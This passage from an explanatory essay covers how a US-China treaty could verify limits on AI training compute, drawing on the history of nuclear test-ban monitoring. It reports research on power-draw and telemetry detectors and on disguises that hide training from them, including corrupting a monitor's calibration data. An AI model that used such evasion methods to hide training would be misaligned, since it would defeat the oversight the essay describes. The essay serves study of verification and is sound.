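Satellite images are also useful for following construction over months. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis with company announcements and finds that the two don't always match. Analysts can make out data halls, substations, generators and cooling equipment, but not the chips. A 10 MW load that runs day and night stands out in electricity records, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have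 such loads too, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 ordinary data centres above that size.

### Counting the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favors tracking chips from the factory because hidden sites are hard to find. An inspector who knows how many chips exist and where each one is does not need to search for buildings.

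Public sources are far from accounting for every chip. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owning company, but its search for large data centres located only 15% of the total. They think much of the rest could be traced, which would leave perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. A million chips as fast as the one in the example could perform 3 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, three times the limit under the most permissive ban. To rule out a hidden 90-day run of 10^26 operations, an inventory would have to account for all but about 0.16% of the world's chips.

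Manufacturers' records would supply some of the missing information, and because there are so few manufacturers, tracking new chips looks feasible with existing methods. Chips already sold are harder to track because states would have to declare them and inspectors would have to count them, and no international register exists for either purpose.

### The earthquake problem again

A monitor who has found a data centre and counted its chips still doesn't know what the chips are used for. Companies use the same chips for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests, and for training many models small enough to be legal. Monitors would have to distinguish these permitted uses from banned training runs, as seismologists had to distinguish earthquakes from nuclear tests.

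Seismologists eventually mostly solved the problem of telling explosions from earthquakes by comparing two kinds of seismic wave. This worked because the way an explosion shakes the ground is determined by physics. No universal physical signal distinguishes a forbidden training run from permitted work. Training does produce patterns in a chip's power use, but they come from software, which the operator can rewrite.

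In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power at the end of each step, when the chip updates the model's parameters. The chip draws less power then because the update depends mostly on memory. Inference has no such step.

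They then disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed training by 28 to 69%. For each disguise, they tested a classifier trained on the other three. It detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time and the hardest one 48 to 88% of the time. Adding a rule aimed at the dip in power raised the detection rate for the hardest disguise to at least 98%, but they wrote the rule after seeing that disguise, so this is weak evidence that the classifier would detect a new one.

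In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the permitted work and flagged anything that differed from it, rather than teaching a detector what training looks like. On a single H200, the monitor caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If monitors on all 32,000 chips in the example performed equally well, inspectors would face about 87,000 false alarms a day. They could ignore alarms from isolated chips, since a large run needs thousands at once, but nobody has tested such a rule on a real data centre. An operator could also undermine the monitor by including training in the recordings used to set its alarm level. When training made up about 5% of those recordings, the monitor missed one form of hidden training completely and gave no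 sign that anything was wrong.

A meter on the whole building's supply would be easier to install. In large training runs, the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so power use rises and falls rhythmically. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated this in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, and their detector found at least 96% of undisguised runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. But training runs last long enough to be observed for a whole day, and over a day the detector still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small trials, the disguise also multiplied the compute needed for the same result by roughly two to four. The power data came from a model of a data centre, however, and because the detector responds to the rhythm, other machinery with a similar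 cycle would also set it off.

None of these detectors measures how large a run is. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, expected a site's energy use to give a reasonable estimate of its operations, at least for large violations. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* is much less encouraging. It starts from a simple relation:

*P* = *rF* + *P*₀

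Here *P* is the power, *F* the number of operations per second, *r* the energy each operation takes, and *P*₀ the power used for cooling and idling. A meter measures only *P*. The operator can alter *r* by changing the number format, the data or the voltage, so the same power trace could come from very different amounts of computing.

From measurements on A100s, the three researchers calculated that a verifier with only a power meter might miss hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. That was the worst case, but one schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 0.41 times that capacity. When the verifier could re-run the declared work under observation, along with other restrictions, the limit on hidden work fell to 0.059. The 32,000-chip site has a theoretical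 capacity of 2.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If the same fractions held there, an entire run of 10^26 operations could be hidden at 0.41. Even at 0.059, there would be room for 1.5 × 10^25 operations, enough to break two of the four proposed bans.

### Going inside

Governments could use inspection sooner than any other method. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and setting up cameras at once, whereas most other methods need years of research. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes also putting foreign inspectors inside AI companies, with access to job logs, code and internal messages. These inspectors would have a far better chance of identifying a forbidden run than anyone taking meter readings from outside. The case for them is based on argument rather than a trial, and they could still examine only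 the sites and records they knew about.

With attestation, hardware would do part of this work by producing a tamper-evident record of how chips were used, much as the sealed "black boxes" of 1962 were meant to record earthquakes without foreign staff. Chips already report their own power, temperature and activity. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected such readings from 93 training jobs, 59 of them disguised, and from 40 inference jobs and 19 unrelated ones. Gargiulo and Kulp put the method's average accuracy at 98%, falling to 43% against the hardest disguise.

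The larger problem is that the operator's software reads those sensors and could substitute an old recording for the live readings. Attestation is supposed to prevent this, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham wrote in November 2026 that the necessary tamper-resistant sensors and monitoring software did not yet exist. A chip's response time to distant servers could also show roughly where it is. But someone who extracted the chip's secret signing key could fake the response, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that present chips could withstand an attack by a determined state.

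Another approach is to make the operator declare every job and then check a sample. In June 2026 Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposed a way to do this with existing parts:

1. Devices called network taps copy the data passing through a data centre's cables and compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change.
2. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data.
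3. Later the verifier picks jobs at random, and the operator must supply data that match the hashes.
4. A secure facility repeats those jobs and checks that the results agree with the declaration.

Sampling works because a cheater has to escape detection in every check. If 1% of the declared jobs were false and each check reliably exposed a false one, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. Cankaya estimates in *Research Note* that taps on a data centre's outside links would cost less than 0.01% of what the data centre costs, though tapping the much heavier traffic between its chips is harder.

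The secure facility is the weak point, since neither government would trust a computer that the other had built. Cankaya suggests that each side repeat the job on its own machines within a controlled site and compare answers. Cryptographic proofs could in principle replace the repetition, but *Verde* (2025) estimates that producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original job. Ordinary faults will also cause mismatches, and inspectors will need experience of these before they can recognise a deliberate one.

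Practical experience with monitoring AI hardware is only beginning to accumulate. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two projects but reports no results from either. In one, Amodo, a hardware firm, is piloting network taps on a rack of H200s. In the other, a government-funded team tries to defeat the safeguards at a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, thought states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. That may be right, but much of the evidence so far comes from single chips and simulations. The Geneva experts' 1958 estimates, which did not hold up, had a similarly narrow basis.

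### Hidden sites and scattered runs

Attestation and re-running give a verifier information about the chips inside the system. The method in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) does not cover undeclared chips, which a state that meant to cheat would have strong reason to use. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though one at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

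A developer could also spread a run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of about 5,000 chips might carry out a large run together. Seven such groups would supply the 32,000 chips in the example, and each would draw about 7 MW, less than satellites can reliably detect. One possible remedy is to limit the data that can pass between groups of chips, leaving enough for text but too little for efficient joint training. Inspectors would have to install and check those limits at many more places, so a treaty aimed at a few enormous runs may require monitoring fairly small data centres.

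### A scale that keeps moving

Even with a perfect count of operations, a government would not know how capable a model is. Researchers keep finding algorithms that get more out of the same compute, so a run that complies with the treaty can eventually produce the kind of model the threshold was meant to prevent. Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, which is why the strictest 2025 proposal sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on such work. A finished model may also solve harder problems if it has more computing time to reason about each one. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) points out that this can add abilities without a new training run. He still defends training compute as a near-term target, though not as a permanent measure, because a very large run is a visible industrial event.

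Test-ban monitors had a related problem in estimating an explosion's yield from its seismic magnitude, but they could calibrate each test site because its geology doesn't change. Testing a model can likewise show what a certain amount of compute achieved with the algorithms available at the time, but the result goes out of date as algorithms improve, and a developer may keep the improvements secret.

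Better algorithms also always make a fixed compute threshold more permissive, whereas an error in the yield formula could make a country look either guilty or innocent. The parties would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would make monitoring harder. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a dangerous model by a factor of ten, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to 10^25. Monitors would then have to find a 90-day run that draws 4.5 MW instead of 45 MW, and satellites might miss it.

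## Would states accept the inspections and the remaining doubt?

Monitors could learn far more about a training run inside a data centre than outside it, so a treaty would depend on governments letting them in. Governments would still have to accept some doubt, since no existing method finds every hidden run. Daley, a professor at Canada's Western University, draws this lesson from the 1963 deadlock over whether to allow three inspections or seven. Each government had based its number on how much doubt it could accept, not on a seismologist's calculation, and he expects similar judgements to decide an AI agreement.

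### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley works through a deliberately demanding example. The United States and China agree to declare in advance every training run above a certain size, and a joint technical body compares records from the chips with chip inventories. The agreement caps nothing and only gives each side warning of what the other is building. Even so, he argues, the two governments could get caught in a loop:

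1. To check that a run stayed below the limit, monitors ask about the chips, their connections, the network traffic and the work itself. The answers also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise computing power and which sites do national-security work.
2. The inspected state fears espionage and restricts access.
3. The other state is now less sure that its rival is complying.
4. Politicians and security agencies whose consent the treaty needs point to this doubt and demand stricter verification.
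5. Stricter verification requires more access, which makes the fear of espionage worse.

As AI software gets better at spotting a forbidden run, it also gets better at extracting secrets from data that looks harmless. Even a series of reports that state only whether a laboratory complied could reveal how often it runs experiments. A state must also worry about what its rival's future software will find in data stored today. Seismic monitoring largely avoided this problem, because a better seismograph picks up smaller explosions but reveals little about the host country's industry.

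Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means the system would separate the answer inspectors need under the treaty from all other information. The inspected state could check what the monitors had collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on inspectors' promises to ignore whatever else they saw. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited verification tasks, but Daley writes that whether filterability would work against a state "remains conjecture". It also could not stop an intelligence service from combining the filtered answers with information from elsewhere.

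Missile negotiators solved a similar problem in the 1980s. The United States first demanded inspections of Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them at its own sites. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes the solution. Inspectors got access to only one production plant, where a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without exposing the details of the permitted ones. American officials signed the treaty knowing that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. A similar device for AI would be harder to build, since the same chips do both forbidden and permitted work.

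### Why states refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman consider that treaty an exception. Most arms control fails, they argue, because monitoring that reveals enough to prove compliance also reveals enough to endanger the state that permits it. They model one state that might arm secretly and another that watches from outside. An agreement without inspections can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*W* − *V*) − *k*

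The left side is the expected punishment for cheating. *S* is the value the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the monitor catches a round that has not succeeded. The right side is the temptation to cheat. *W* is what the state could expect from a conflict once armed, *V* is what it gets if the deal collapses, and *k* is the cost of arming. The factor δ, just below 1, discounts future payoffs.

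Inspections make violations easier to detect, but inspectors may also discover weaknesses that would help their own government in a conflict. If that advantage is large enough, no level of inspection will satisfy both sides.

The formula also shows when monitoring stops helping. If one secret training run gave a state a lasting lead, *W* could be so large that even certain detection would not deter that state. If a run was almost sure to succeed before anyone could respond, λ would be close to 1 and (1 − λ) close to zero, so a better τ would make almost no difference. Coe and Vaynman assume that arming takes many rounds, which may be less true of AI than of missiles and warships.

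Governments can badly misread a refusal to admit inspectors, as the United States did with Iraq. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office responsible for his personal security. That office also had the job of concealing weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to look there. But Iraq had dismantled those programmes. Saddam obstructed the inspectors because he feared that the United States would use their findings to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. A government that kept inspectors out of a data centre would invite the same conclusion, even if it had nothing forbidden inside.

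Some technologies make this trade-off worse than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies, asking how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones and how widely each technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. Spies could tell a battleship from a cargo ship, so the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s needed no inspectors. Nuclear plants are harder to judge, because the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But they are separate from the rest of the economy, so inspectors who enter one learn little about anything else. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal secrets from their nuclear industry, but not from other industries.

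Vaynman and Volpe find almost no agreements on technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, a combination they call the "dead zone". Anti-satellite weapons entered this zone in the 1970s, when ordinary spacecraft became capable of attacking satellites and armed forces and businesses came to depend on space. By these criteria, AI chips are in it too. Daley places large training clusters somewhere between the dead zone and easier cases, because they are conspicuous industrial sites that depend on a few suppliers. They are easier to find and count, but inspectors would still need the kind of access that states have refused for dead-zone technologies to establish what the clusters are doing.

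### Who decides how much doubt is acceptable

For the political half of his loop, Daley relies on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. Instruments have measurable limits, but in her account politicians decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable, and some exploit honest uncertainty. Opponents of a complete test ban assumed ideal conditions for muffling an explosion in a cavity. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to build the cavity and what a state would risk if caught. Both sides made technical claims, but they could not use science to settle which standard to apply.

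Both sides could read the evidence on AI monitoring just as selectively. In Kimpson, Baker and Graham's simulation, disguised training escaped detection more often over five minutes than over a whole day. An opponent of a treaty would quote the five-minute rate, and a supporter would quote the whole-day rate.

Coe and Vaynman think accounts like Gallagher's overemphasize domestic politics. In their view, hawks can block agreements only because the inspections that would satisfy them are too dangerous for the other side to accept. The events of 1963 fit both explanations, since Khrushchev feared spies and the Senate might have rejected a complete ban anyway. Filterability would address the fear of spies but do much less to win over a Senate majority that didn't want the treaty.

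*Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), an essay by Panda and James McKeon, also treats politics as the main obstacle to nuclear verification, and it warns against planning for every worst case. The more dangerous a technology is, the harder governments find it to stop worrying about the worst case. American planners, for example, never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. A verification system that had to rule out every imaginable violation would never satisfy anyone.

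That is good advice for nuclear tests, because one small hidden test adds little to a large arsenal. It is harder to follow if one hidden training run could be catastrophic. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), whose draft agreement for MIRI would be led by the United States and China, count human extinction among the risks of premature superintelligence. Anyone who shares that fear will reasonably demand a stricter standard than the test ban ever met. Much of the argument over "adequate" verification is therefore about how dangerous AI is, which better monitoring can't settle.

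### Baker's two conditions

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) offers the most hopeful reading of the nuclear record. It covers treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, treaties limiting American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and test bans. In each group, the strongest verification system had no known major failure. This record is somewhat less impressive than it sounds, because any undetected violations would be missing from it and few states are known to have attempted a violation.

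Weaker systems did fail. International inspectors concentrated on the nuclear sites that states had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb this way, and governments then strengthened the inspections. Baker concludes that with two preparations, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI treaties would shrink to a level that nuclear arms control has managed:

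- Engineers would need secure, affordable ways to check AI hardware without exposing private data.
- Governments would need to set up a first, incomplete verification system, with the legal powers to extend it quickly when the political will arose.

Baker points out that nearly all states disclose the locations of their nuclear power facilities, and that Washington and Moscow even exchanged those of their nuclear weapon bases. But Vaynman and Volpe's work suggests that states tolerated nuclear inspectors because the inspectors learned little about anything else, which would not be true in a commercial data centre. Baker's argument therefore depends heavily on his first condition.

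Researchers have made some progress on filterability. Lawfare describes a working demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic, in which the parties could inspect the code together before running it on private data from several organisations, none of which had to show its data to the others. These were willing partners, however, and a hostile state would also have to trust the machine that runs the code. Governments have not met the second condition at all, because there is not even an incomplete international verification system for AI chips.

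Nuclear history is a popular guide to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on it. Others doubt that it is much of a guide. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rejects the analogy mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that, as with nuclear weapons, governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

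Panda nevertheless thinks verification is one area where the analogy helps, provided people distinguish between two kinds of it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian, while arms-control verification lets treaty partners check each other. An American-Chinese limit on training runs would be an arms-control agreement, but much of the daily work would be accounting for chips in commercial buildings, which resembles the IAEA's work. The agreement would also depend on domestic law. In Daley's example, national laws require companies to keep the records that the joint body examines, so a government that cannot regulate its own AI companies could not carry out the treaty.

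### An expert group for AI

Panda and McKeon propose an exchange between verification experts and want technical work to start now, even if an agreement seems unlikely. Daley proposes something similar, modelled on the Group of Scientific Experts, which tested seismic monitoring for two decades before the CTBT. Government agencies, AI laboratories, chip makers, cloud companies and independent scientists would test what each monitoring method detects, what sensitive information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.

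An AI group could not take twenty years, because a compute threshold may be out of date long before then. It would also lack the established disarmament institutions the seismologists had. Daley therefore suggests short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially or in each country separately. Unofficial contacts have produced useful ideas before, such as the "black boxes" of 1962.

One such contact already exists. On 24 November 2026, American, Chinese and other researchers published a joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The researchers divide verification into methods based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and discuss how the two countries could develop tools that both would trust. They acknowledge that these methods vary in maturity and need more testing. The seismic group earned its authority by running trials, but nobody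 has yet run a joint American-Chinese trial for AI.

Publishing every weakness found in trials would show states how to evade detection, so Daley proposes that a security-cleared or jointly trusted panel keep the sensitive methods secret and release only its conclusions and margins of uncertainty. Both governments would have to trust that panel, which may be difficult given that the scientists in 1959 split strictly by nationality.

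Companies hold most of the relevant secrets, whereas seismic monitoring was largely government work. Chemical manufacturers in a similar position pressed for limits on inspection to protect their trade secrets when the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention was being negotiated. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that most leading American and Chinese AI companies probably already know the industry's general technical figures, so publishing them would do little harm. These figures could help governments choose a threshold, but checking a particular run would require data that companies guard much more closely.

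### What should trigger an inspection

Under the CTBT, 51 states vote on each request for an inspection. Two rivals would have no neutral majority to decide for them, so they would need to agree in advance what evidence entitles one side to inspect. That evidence might be a shipment of chips missing from the inventory, or a computing job that gave a different result when a verifier reran it. The dispute over Lop Nor shows the value of such rules, since the two governments had no agreed way to judge a faint signal.

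In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification provisions of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. START I, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet long-range weapons, scored highest at 59, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. They attribute the highest scores more to political symmetry between the parties than to the danger of the weapons. They recommend concentrating on how deeply inspectors can look and what triggers their visits, but they had given those two factors extra weight in the score. The score also measures how demanding the provisions were, not how well they worked. For AI, they consider reporting rules and inspection triggers more realistic than deep access to systems and training data.

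A trigger also has to be reliable. If every false alarm from a monitor like Kimpson's justified a visit to a large site, inspectors would be there constantly. A stricter trigger would protect the host's secrets better but let more violations through. The parties would therefore need joint trials before they could write a sensible rule.

Inspections would also have to happen fast, because a finished model is a set of files that its owner can copy and hide. The CTBT's six-day deadline for inspectors to arrive might be quick enough for a 90-day run on 32,000 chips. With ten times as many chips, the same run would take nine days, and suspicion would have to arise within the first three for inspectors to arrive before it ended. Daley writes that finding a violation only after the model has been trained and copied provides information but no warning. He wants records that monitors can check during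 training, a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that increase in steps, from closer inspection to the loss of market access.

None of this helps if one side doesn't want restraint. Daley concedes that a country expecting a lasting lead would have little reason to accept monitoring, while its rival might welcome it. His proposal assumes that neither side is confident of such a lead. An analysis in War on the Rocks found that arms control is possible even when relations are tense, and Jane Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues, according to the New Books Network, that political upheaval at home can open the way to it. But neither side in those cases necessarily expected a lasting lead, so they don't show that a country expecting one would accept monitoring.

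### What governments and companies have begun

The AI industry has asked for verification tools more clearly than governments have. According to Amodo, leading figures at all the major AI developers appealed to the US government in July 2026 for help in pacing AI development.

The United States and China have agreed mostly to talks. After President Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, China announced a dialogue on AI as a formal result of the summit, but Washington at first did not issue a matching statement (Asia Society, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*). In September the two governments proposed notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Days later they agreed to set up a channel for handling such incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and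 the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

At another summit, held in Shenzhen on 19 November, the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China just before the summit. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained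 how that would work.

Neither has announced any way to check these commitments. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing forum with subgroups of technical officials and industry representatives, who could at least begin to discuss how to check them. The incident channel could not serve as a check itself, because each government would choose what to report, and a government hiding a training run would not report it.
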